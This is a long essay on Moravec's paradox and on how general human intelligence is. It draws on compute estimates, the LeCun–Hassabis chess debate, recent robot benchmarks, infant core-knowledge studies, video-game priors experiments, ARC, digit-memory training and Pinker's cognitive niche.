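1. Each of the optic nerve's million fibers signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
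2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion (10^9) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina does, which may not be true. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) calculated a similar figure from the brain's synapses. The brain has about 100 trillion of them, each firing 1 to 100 times a second on average, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Erdil says a single H100, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers, has about the same raw computing power.

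At the other extreme, people are slow and unreliable at arithmetic. Moravec estimated that they do general calculation at less than one instruction a second, at least a hundred trillion times slower than his estimate for the brain as a whole. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. Someone adding 47 and 38 has to picture the figures, remember the rules and keep track of what to carry, and probably uses billions of neurons to do what a calculator does with a small circuit.

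Chess falls in between. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. An ordinary computer would therefore need about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since Kasparov played almost as well, Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency.

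That fraction depends on how wastefully Deep Blue searched. A phone can now run programs that beat any human player, so the same reasoning would give a smaller fraction today. Even so, a champion would by this measure be vastly better at chess than anyone is at arithmetic, which suggests that strong players do more than calculate one move at a time. Experiments on their memory suggest that they also recognize familiar arrangements of pieces.

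### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

According to The Decoder, LeCun said "Chess. We suck" on the podcast that started his dispute with Hassabis. He blamed people's slow search and limited memory. The number of move sequences to search grows very quickly. If each player has about 30 legal moves in every position, there are more than 700 million ways to play the next three moves on each side.

LeCun added that computers mastered physics and calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. He has made this comparison for years. In an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he estimated that a cat's brain has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. The largest language models of the time had about as many parameters, but he thought the cat understood the physical world much better. Mark Liberman, who wrote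 the post, cautioned that a synapse is much more complicated than a parameter. He also noted that "smart" can refer to many different abilities, and that cats can't summarize the news.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues apply the argument to Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly difficult, so they conclude that chess isn't very hard and that people are bad at it. They accept that people adapt extremely well to tasks that mattered in their evolution, but deny that people can reach a high level at many tasks outside that range. They use Carlsen as an example of how low the human limit can be.

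Hassabis replied that Carlsen may not play perfectly, because his memory and his time for each move are limited, but that his play is still incredible for a brain that evolved for foraging. He and LeCun agree that limited speed and memory hold Carlsen back, but LeCun takes this as a sign that the brain is specialized for other things, while Hassabis thinks any real system would have such limits, however general.

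Comparing people with computers is a strange way to judge whether a person is good at something. In 1996 Kasparov beat Deep Blue with three wins, two draws and a loss. The next year he raised his rating above 2,800, which according to Moravec no player had done before, and then lost to an improved Deep Blue. If being good at chess means keeping up with the best machine, Kasparov stopped being good at it while he was playing better than ever. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that human chess was always poor and that the machine only made this obvious. It was indeed possible to play much better than Kasparov, but his level at one task is little evidence of how many tasks he could have learned.

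Their other example has a similar problem. They say that asking an educated adult to compose a symphony like Beethoven's is enough to show the hubris of calling human intelligence general. Most adults would fail, but Beethoven's symphonies show that a human brain can do it.

### Why slow abilities may be the general ones

Moravec's paradox supports the conclusions that the effort a task takes people is a bad measure of how much computation it requires, and that evolution has tuned some human abilities very heavily. LeCun's argument also depends on the claim that people's slowness at chess and calculus shows their intelligence is specialized, but that doesn't follow. Chess and calculus are far too recent for people to have evolved abilities specifically for them. A mind that consisted only of finely tuned survival skills couldn't learn calculus even slowly, just as LeCun's cat can't.

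Specialized devices tend to be fast at one thing. Moravec notes that Deep Blue could perform the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second only when playing chess, because it had chips built for chess. For any other work, it had about a three-thousandth of that power. He adds that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialized one, but its owners can reprogram it when the task changes. If Carlsen plays chess with abilities that he could equally have used to learn law or Portuguese, we should expect him to lose to a machine that only plays chess.

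Slowness at a task doesn't prove that people are using a general ability. They may be slow at chess because they rely on specialized abilities, such as recognizing objects by sight, that suit the game poorly. If so, they might be able to learn only new tasks that resemble old ones closely enough. To find out whether the ability is general, we have to look at the variety of tasks people can learn, rather than how fast they perform them.

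Moravec thought that people were strong in areas that had long been important for survival and weak in areas far from them. He pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers are a rising flood that has already covered the lowlands. He said that people live on the peaks and reach the rest only with great effort, with a few people working in each area. In this picture, the human mind is very uneven. But people can do arithmetic and memorize things, and before computers existed they did all of that work themselves.

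The genome doesn't fully specify the abilities on the peaks, either. Erdil points out that it is far too small to describe each of the brain's connections. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte. A genome that small could still specify a large, regular layout, but not everything in an adult's brain. Erdil concludes that evolution mostly shaped the brain's architecture and ways of learning, along with some basic instincts. Moravec made the same comparison in 1998, and thought that an insect's genome was large enough to specify all its neural connections but a person's was not.

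If they are right, people have to learn even the skills that evolution has tuned most heavily. One reader of Erdil's essay objected that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers working it out from scratch in the first years of life. Another replied that walking is easy in the sense that almost everyone with an ordinary upbringing learns to do it well. Walking and calculus may then differ mainly in how much evolution helps the learner.

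### Which tasks get counted

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. He argues that researchers have instead looked only at the tasks that interest them. The table gives some of his examples.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Searching the web |
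| Hard for AI | Playing soccer | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and AI, like tic-tac-toe, are routine for programmers. Tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices, see so little progress that serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Soccer, which is easy for people but hard for AI, is interesting because people prove that it can be done. Web search, which is hard for people but easy for AI, is interesting because it makes people more productive. If there were 100 tasks of each of these four kinds, you couldn't predict how hard a task was for AI from how hard it was for people. But someone who looked only at the kinds that include soccer and web search would find that every task that was easy for people was hard for AI, and the reverse.

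Narayanan hasn't counted tasks either, so he has shown that the inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is unproven, not that it is false. And if the two were unrelated, the effort a task takes people would still be a poor guide to the computation it requires. His objection is a bigger problem for Goldfeder and colleagues, who use the paradox to treat what people find hard as a sign of what the human mind was not built for. When the same things are hard for machines, the problems themselves may be hard, and people's failure at them is little evidence about people in particular.

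Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well when every rule was known in advance, as in chess, and badly on real problems that called for common sense. In January 2026, Narayanan still considered reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research very much unsolved. He suggests that this is partly because a chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once, while nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a mind could learn without the older abilities underneath it. This would make it harder to divide human abilities into old, tuned ones and new, general ones, because the new ones would constantly depend on the old ones.

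### Can the paradox predict anything?

Narayanan thinks the paradox has no predictive power. Computer vision used to be a standard example of what machines couldn't do, but people stopped mentioning it after deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Erdil agrees that Moravec's explanation is inadequate. Basic communication is very old, for example, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. But he thinks a revised version can predict the order in which AI will master different tasks.

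In Erdil's version, evolution heavily refines an ability only if the ability is old and improvements in it have long helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Being good at communication brought little advantage when nobody else was good at it, and the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new. He adds that AI should do best where it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

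He also explains why people misjudge difficulty. They call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than the average person, but heavily tuned abilities vary little between people, so tasks that rely on them seem easy. A reader of the essay illustrated this with the marathon. The fastest runners finish in about two hours, and an ordinary person can walk the distance in about nine, which is four and a half times as long. An ordinary chess player given four and a half times as long to think as a grandmaster would usually still lose.

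In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and much writing and music before it took over the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) used the same reasoning against an economic study that had counted a need for scientific skills as a reason a task would resist automation by language models. He argued that machines do not have to compete with a highly efficient human ability in science, as they do in seeing and moving.

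So far, AI has mostly developed as Moravec expected. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) observed in September that virtually all visible progress in AI was in work that can be done inside a computer, and that ordinary people had no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. But language models had an enormous supply of text to learn from, so their lead over robots might be due more to data than to how human abilities evolved.

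### Robots in late 2026

Robots have improved faster than some specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges for them, including turning a sock inside out, using a key and spreading peanut butter. He thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson changed his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, but warned that the same robot might fail with different lighting, a different table or a different sock.

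Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data because the robots used a model already trained on many other physical tasks. A comparison model without that training succeeded at none of them. Figure, another robot maker, tested its humanoids on chores such as making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. These are the companies' own figures, but they cover whole sets of trials, so they are more informative than a video of one success.

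Physical Intelligence concludes that a shortage of data explains the paradox. Nobody posts instructions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Figure's results fit this explanation. But it doesn't replace the evolutionary one, since people may be unable to describe these skills because evolution made them automatic. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems learn from far more data overall than a brain does. If so, the brain must make better use of its data in the areas where people are still ahead.

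A robot's reliability depends heavily on how narrow its job is. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports the French company Gobano's claim that its robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. The robot worked at 68% of a person's pace and did nothing else. The machinery is no longer the main obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes robot hands that match or surpass human dexterity. It also says that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. But it is still much easier for a robot to do a job once than to do it hundreds of times a day for years.

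Running doesn't fit Moravec's explanation well, because it is one of the oldest human skills and robots can now outrun people. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet Fung (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can yet reliably do a household's laundry from basket to ironing board. A track is predictable and has a fixed finish line, while a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape when picked up. Narayanan describes much the same difference between chess and law. In both movement and reasoning, machines have done best where the situation is fixed and success is easy to recognize, regardless of how old the skill is.

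Robots still have trouble with chores such as buttoning a shirt, turning a key and spreading peanut butter, which our ancestors on the savanna never did. Evolution prepared human hands and eyes for handling objects in general, and people learn to handle objects that didn't exist a century ago without much difficulty. Hand-eye coordination is therefore a broad ability, even though it is one of the most heavily tuned that people have.

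## How well do human skills and learning carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

How quickly people learn something new depends partly on how much of it they already know. Someone who picks up a garlic press for the first time already knows that it won't pass through her hand, that it will fall if she lets go, and that someone made it for a purpose. She only has to find out what it's for. Psychologists have studied which assumptions people bring to a task and what happens when those assumptions don't fit it. They have also tested whether practice at one task helps with others.

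### What infants already expect

Babies can't describe their expectations, so researchers measure how long they look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains the method. An experimenter shows an infant one scene until she gets used to it, then shows her another that differs in a particular way. If she looks longer at the new scene, she can probably tell the two apart. Researchers use this method to test whether babies notice when something impossible seems to happen, such as two solid objects occupying the same space.

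Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, concluded from studies of infants, animals and adults in different cultures that people start life with a few separate systems for understanding the world. They described four of these systems. One leads people to expect objects to hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect each other only by touching. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks show some of these expectations before any visual experience. Another system leads people to expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means, which infants don't expect of inanimate objects.

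A third system represents places by their geometry. Young children who have lost their bearings use the shape of the room to work out where they are, and sometimes ignore an obvious clue like a colored wall. The fourth estimates numbers. Six-month-old babies can tell two large quantities apart if one is twice the other, such as 16 dots and 8. Adults can do this without counting when the larger quantity is only 15% to 30% greater. The Munduruku, who live in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers beyond three, but they compare large quantities as accurately as educated adults in France.

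Spelke and Kinzler suggested that a fifth system might pick out members of one's own group. In one study they cite, one-year-olds in Boston were more likely to reach for a snack if the person offering it had spoken English rather than French. Later work has extended the list to six systems, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026).

Not everyone accepts that core knowledge systems exist. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes core knowledge as the strongest version of a hypothesis about why impossible events surprise babies. A baby who looks longer at such an event has noticed something, but she might have learned what to expect during her first months. The studies of newborns and chicks are good evidence against learning as the explanation, but only for some of the abilities.

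Spelke and Kinzler reject both the idea that the mind is a single general learner and massive modularity, the idea that it consists of hundreds or thousands of special-purpose devices. Infants seem to use one system for all inanimate objects, with no separate systems for food or tools. If that is right, the assumptions people are born with are few and very broad. The expectation that an object will hold together when it moves is as useful with a phone as with an apple, though it doesn't help with sand or water. People can also overcome these assumptions when they are wrong. Children revise their idea of number when they learn to count, and physicists make precise predictions about particles that don't move along unbroken paths.

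### A video game without its clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's assumptions help them with a new task. The researchers built a game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, takes a key and brings it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but not what the goal was.

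The researchers then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and the same shortest route to the door. In one version, the ladders looked normal but worked differently. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
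| Plain colored blocks replace the ladders, key, door and dangers | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Appearances mislead, so the dangers look like coins and ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
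| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Not knowing which block was the key added about two and a half minutes to players' times. But decoys that hid which blocks were real objects added more than three further minutes. Before the decoys appeared, players had apparently relied on the very general assumption that anything that stands out is worth investigating. When players couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave similarly, they took nearly three minutes longer.

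Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions that mattered most are also the ones children acquire earliest. Infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and start to group similar things at three to five months, but they can't recognize individual objects quickly until about 18 months. The match is suggestive, though it comes from a single game.

Without any of the visual clues, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute average may therefore make the game look easier than it was.

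To check whether the altered games were harder simply because they were more cluttered, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and started with no information about keys or monsters. The program took about four million actions whether or not the pictures made sense. People finished a small game of this kind in about 3,000 actions with meaningful pictures and 6,500 without them. The program was slower only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network had a built-in assumption about similarity.

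These figures show how much people's speed depends on a world that fits their assumptions. They also suggest that people learn quickly even when many of those assumptions fail. At the same pace of about 3,000 actions a minute, a 20-minute game takes about 60,000 actions, far fewer than the 2018 program needed for an easier game. But the players could still rely on knowing that objects fall, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals.

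Knowing that games have goals can mislead people. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The players assumed they were supposed to reach the princess and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Puzzles built from core knowledge

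Chollet wanted to compare people and machines fairly, so he based the ARC puzzles on core knowledge to try to prevent anyone from doing well just by having studied more. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. Others require completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the shape that appears most often.

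The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things, and people never have to count much beyond ten. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the puzzles and the competition based on them, says that all humans share the necessary knowledge and typically acquire it before the age of four.

Chollet reported in 2019 that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles in his ARC benchmark without practice, while no existing machine learning method could make real progress on them. The best AI systems now solve nearly all of the original set. His evidence about people came from only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that most people can solve them. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) notes that some are difficult even for humans.

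People's success on ARC shows that they can apply familiar ideas flexibly. What counts as an object can change from one puzzle to the next. Two touching squares might be parts of one shape in one puzzle and separate things in another, and a solver has to work out which from a few examples. People can do this even when the puzzle's rule is new to them, so they aren't just recalling answers.

But the puzzles don't test how well people would do with rules that don't involve objects, counting or shapes, because Chollet left such rules out. Suppose someone rearranged the cells of every grid in the same random order, much like LeCun's scrambled optic nerve. Each puzzle would still follow a definite rule, and a simple program that knew the order could put the cells back. But people would see only scattered colored squares, with no shapes to move or symmetry to complete, and their scores would almost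 certainly fall a long way.

Chollet acknowledged that psychologists hadn't settled what people's innate knowledge consists of, and that the ARC puzzles might not capture it well. No one had shown that people who did well on ARC would also do well at other things. He thought a machine that solved the puzzles as well as people do could probably learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and said it could be completely wrong.

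### From seven digits to 82

In May 1978 Steve Faloon, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, began an experiment in which he listened to random digits, one per second, and tried to repeat them in order. Like most people, he could repeat about seven at first. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who ran the experiment with William Chase, recalls in Nautilus that on the fourth day Faloon said his limit seemed to be eight or nine. The next day he repeated eleven. After two years and more than 200 sessions, he reached 82.

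Faloon was a serious runner, and he had started to turn the digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned digits that couldn't be times into ages, so 896 became 89.6 years, the age of a very old man. He then arranged these short groups of digits into larger groups, which helped him recall them in order.

Faloon's memory in general had not improved. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, report that the number of consonants he could repeat did not increase. He still kept only three or four items in short-term memory and stored nearly everything else in long-term memory as running times and ages. Early in the training, when he averaged 16 digits, the experimenters gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, and his score fell by about 20%. With lists made up entirely of running times,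 it rose by more than 25%.

His method did work for other people. A second runner learned it and reached 68 digits. A woman who turned digits into dates and times of day, but had no system for putting the groups in order, stopped improving at about 18 digits. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits using historical dates or concrete nouns and a series of imagined places.

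Faloon's skill was extremely narrow, since it didn't even carry over from digits to letters, but the learning that produced it was less narrow. No part of his brain had evolved to remember long lists of digits, yet within a week he had begun to find a way around a limit he thought was fixed. To remember letters, he would presumably have needed a different system, perhaps one based on names or abbreviations, and nothing in the experiment suggests that he couldn't have invented one.

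### What chess masters remember

Chess masters have a similarly narrow kind of memory. Adriaan de Groot found that they could look at a position for five to ten seconds and put almost every piece back in its place, while beginners could replace only three or four. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon tried the same test with pieces placed at random, and masters did as badly as everyone else. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember real positions well because they have learned to recognize a vast number of common patterns.

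In 1996 Simon and Fernand Gobet reviewed a number of these experiments and found that strong players do remember random positions a little better than weak ones, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up even by chance. This supports the original explanation, because the advantage still depends on knowledge of chess.

Chase and Ericsson describe the same effect in other fields. In one study, the most experienced programmers could recall 18 lines of a real computer program, but only six when the lines were in random order. In another, people learned both go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. The experimenters then showed them the same arrangement twice, turning it sideways and swapping the colors between showings so that they wouldn't recognize it. When the players thought it came from a game of go, they remembered nearly twice as many of the patterns that matter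 in go as of those that matter in gomoku. When they thought it came from gomoku, they remembered more of the gomoku patterns.

### Do chess lessons help with math?

If expertise consists mostly of knowledge about one subject, it shouldn't help much with others. Many parents and teachers hope that a child who learns chess will get better at math, or that one who learns the violin will get better at reading. Psychologists call such an improvement far transfer, because the tasks have little in common.

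Giovanni Sala, Gobet and their colleagues have combined the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises. Some of these experiments seemed to find far transfer, but Sala and Gobet found that the benefits nearly disappeared in experiments that compared the children with others who had started a different activity. This comparison is the fairest because children who start an exciting new activity may get extra attention and expect to do better, and either could raise their scores for a while. People who practiced a memory exercise did usually improve at similar exercises.

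These findings count against the idea that any hard mental exercise strengthens the mind as a whole. They don't count against broad learning, because people don't have to rely on one skill to learn the next. A girl whose chess lessons don't help her math can still take math lessons. To show that her learning was narrow, a critic would need to find that she couldn't learn math from those lessons either.

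Ordinary schooling seems to raise test scores broadly. This is hard to establish because students who already do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that worked around this problem. Some examined what happened when a government raised the school-leaving age. Others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob concluded that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by a few points, with gains across several broad kinds of mental ability.

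Researchers disagree about what those gains mean. School might improve a general ability to reason, which would help with every test. Or it might teach many separate things that tests require, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and concentrating on a dull task. In an earlier study, Ritchie and his colleagues used the scores of Scottish people who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. The scores fit better with education improving particular skills than with it improving a general ability.

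If they are right, schooling isn't an example of far transfer. Its effects are broad because schools teach many subjects for ten years or more, while a chess course covers one game for a few months. But the same children learn all these subjects, which is what we would expect if people have narrow skills and a broad ability to learn.

### Life as an octopus

Living in an octopus's body would be an extreme example of an unfamiliar task. Chollet doubts that a human brain could manage it, while Yudkowsky thinks a person at a console could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot. These predictions are compatible because they are about different learners. Chollet is describing a newly made brain, like a baby's, and a baby left alone wouldn't survive for long in a human body either. Yudkowsky's operator is an adult who can watch what each control does and has plenty of time.

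The video game experiment offers modest evidence about how people cope with a changed body. Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys, so that pressing left moved the figure right and pressing down made it jump. The average time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 3. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways had a similar effect. People adapted to either change within minutes, though controlling a few keys is much simpler than controlling eight flexible arms.

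The researchers also made a version that removed the visual clues, reversed gravity and assigned the keys at random. They had great difficulty finishing it themselves, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. A brain in an octopus would face a similar problem because its limbs, senses and surroundings would all be unfamiliar at once. The operator at the console has a much easier task because only the limbs are unfamiliar.

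In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky expects that the part of the brain that controls movement would have been more adaptable if our ancestors had sometimes found themselves in random bodies. He also suggests that people could use Chollet's own software library, Keras, to train a program to control the arms. This would get the arms to move, but whether it counts as human learning depends on whether we are judging a brain alone or a person with tools. Chollet accepts that people become more general when they work together or use outside resources, but he considers the gain incremental and far from universal intelligence.

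### Where learning itself is narrow

People can be broad learners even if each of their skills is narrow, because they can learn each one through its own practice without help from the others. Spelke notes in *Precis of What Babies Know* that in their first six years, children learn a language, the uses of the objects around them and many of their community's customs, with very little explicit teaching. They do this in cultures that differ greatly in technology and ways of life.

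Learning is also measurably narrow in some areas. Hundreds of hours of practice did not increase the number of items Faloon could keep in short-term memory. Adults can follow only three or four moving objects at once, about as many as infants can, and they fail to follow things that don't hold together or don't move along continuous paths. Chollet reports that people's skill at finding short routes often falls to the level of random search when there are very many points or the distances don't fit ordinary geometry. The game with no visual clues took eleven times as long as the original, though the shortest route was the same.

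These limits have different consequences. Most of the game's difficulty came from its appearance, and people who kept trying could still finish it. The limit on short-term memory seems to be fixed, but Faloon got around it by turning digits into something he already understood. Mathematicians do much the same when they use algebra to study four-dimensional space. This method requires finding a way to express the unfamiliar problem in familiar terms, which may not be possible for some problems.

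## How can a brain that evolved for foraging do science?

People have proved theorems about infinite sets, built airliners and walked on the Moon. None of this helped their ancestors survive, so natural selection can't have favored people for being good at it. Anyone who thinks human intelligence is a set of abilities tuned by evolution has to explain why people can do these things, a problem nearly as old as the theory of evolution.

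### Wallace's problem

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, but came to believe that it couldn't account for the human mind. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he put the average brain sizes of apes, people he called savages and people he called civilized in the proportion 10 to 26 to 32. Wallace shared many prejudices of his time, and thought that foragers needed little more intelligence than the animals around them. He wrote that they hunted and fished with no more ingenuity than the jaguar, which he believed dropped saliva into the water as bait. He reasoned that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough for them, yet they had a brain nearly equal to a philosopher's, which he called "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor".

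Wallace thought natural selection makes a species only as capable as it has to be to survive. It can't produce an ability for use thousands of years later. He concluded that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", much as farmers bred the dray horse for work that no wild horse does.

Wallace underestimated how much thought foraging takes, and brain size is a much poorer guide to intelligence than he supposed. But he also argued that people have a capacity for mathematics and abstract thought even if they never use it, and that education can bring it out. That claim about the breadth of human learning has held up much better than his explanation of it.

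Modern writers use the same mismatch as evidence that human intelligence is general. Hassabis does so in his reply to LeCun about chess and the Boeing 747, reported by The Decoder. Yudkowsky does so in his MIRI reply to Chollet, who had inferred from the limited power of human geniuses that a superhuman brain wouldn't achieve much either. Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. Even the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

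These achievements refute the strictest version of the claim that human intelligence is specialized, that people can do only what their ancestors did. They don't measure how general human intelligence is, because a list of achievements includes only tasks at which people succeeded. A list of the tasks nobody has managed might be far longer.

People sometimes succeed at a new task by learning to ignore an old ability, as pilots do. The sense of balance in the inner ear works well when we walk, but it can't distinguish a long, steady turn from level flight. In 1954, researchers at the University of Illinois put 20 pilots with no instrument training into simulated cloud. All of them lost control, after about three minutes on average. With some training, nearly all of them learned to trust the dials over their sensations and turn back safely. They could do this partly because engineers had designed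 dials that human eyes can read, just as the astronauts could work in space because they took air with them.

### Hunting by reasoning

In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) answers Wallace by arguing that foragers need a great deal of intelligence. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal can eat is part of another organism that is better off keeping it. Prey animals evolve speed and armor, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defenses, but this takes many generations. People can invent a trap, or discover that soaking a root makes it safe to eat, within a single lifetime, which is too fast for the prey or the plant to evolve new defenses. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called this way of living the cognitive niche.

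Pinker gives an example from the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who hunt armadillos that live in long burrows several feet underground. They know a burrow is in use when they see a cloud of insects at an entrance. They burn material from old termite nests there, because it gives off heavy smoke, and seal the other entrances when smoke comes out of them. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes in the wrong places, a man tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the others could hear the knot underground. He broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it along the surface above the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo.

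Hunting takes a long time to learn. In the foraging societies Pinker describes, men do not bring home as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and they are most productive at 32. Foragers therefore had plenty of use for reasoning about causes, distances and animal behavior, though not for algebra.

Part of Pinker's answer is that people don't take to science easily. In most times and places, they have had exact words only for one and two and have estimated larger numbers. Their untrained ideas about motion resemble a medieval theory in which a thrown stone carries a force that gradually runs out. But some people invented modern science, and Pinker thinks everyone can learn it.

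Pinker proposes that people apply ways of thinking about physical things to abstract ones. In English, a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, a light goes from green to red, and a meeting goes from three to four. The comparison is useful because the same logic works in each case. If the messenger has gone from Paris to Istanbul, he is no longer in Paris, and if Michael has given his money to Lisa, Michael no longer has it. Someone who understands that a door would have stayed shut if nobody had pushed it can reason in the same way about the cause of a war. He argues that variables and causes are the basic elements of scientific thinking, and that a mind able to think about places and pushes already has a model for both.

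Such phrases don't seem to be just habits of speech that people pick up without noticing the comparison, because children make mistakes that they can't have copied from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which treats a time as a place. In several experiments, people had trouble thinking about time while they were busy with a simple spatial task. These findings show that thinking about space and thinking about time are connected in ordinary people, but not that a physicist depends on the connection when she works with equations. Pinker does note that analogies have often helped scientists make discoveries and teachers explain them.

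If Pinker is right, people start with a few fairly specialized basic ideas, and most of the range of their thinking comes from combining them. His example is language, in which a speaker with about ten choices for each word in a twenty-word sentence can produce about 10^20 different sentences. People would still have trouble with any subject that resembled nothing they already understood. Quantum mechanics may be an example, since physicists can calculate its results with great accuracy but disagree about what the calculations describe.

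Pinker also predicts that genes affecting intelligence, language and social life will show signs of natural selection in the human line. In 2010 he cited FOXP2, a gene that people need for normal speech, as evidence. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and her colleagues examined the gene in a more varied group of people and found no sign of the recent selection that geneticists had reported. The prediction doesn't depend on any one gene, but it needs stronger evidence than FOXP2 now provides.

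### A brain area for reading

Reading is a useful case because researchers can see what it does to the brain. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so people can't have evolved a brain area for it. Yet every skilled reader has a small area on the underside of the brain's left half that responds strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place in readers of English and readers of Chinese.

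Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain how the brain acquires a reading area with a theory they call neuronal recycling. They propose that a new skill takes over a part of the brain that already does something similar. The reading area, for example, belongs to a region that recognizes objects by sight, and it is connected to the language areas. In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), they apply the theory to arithmetic as well. According to *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, neuronal recycling has become the dominant explanation of how the brain acquires areas for cultural inventions.

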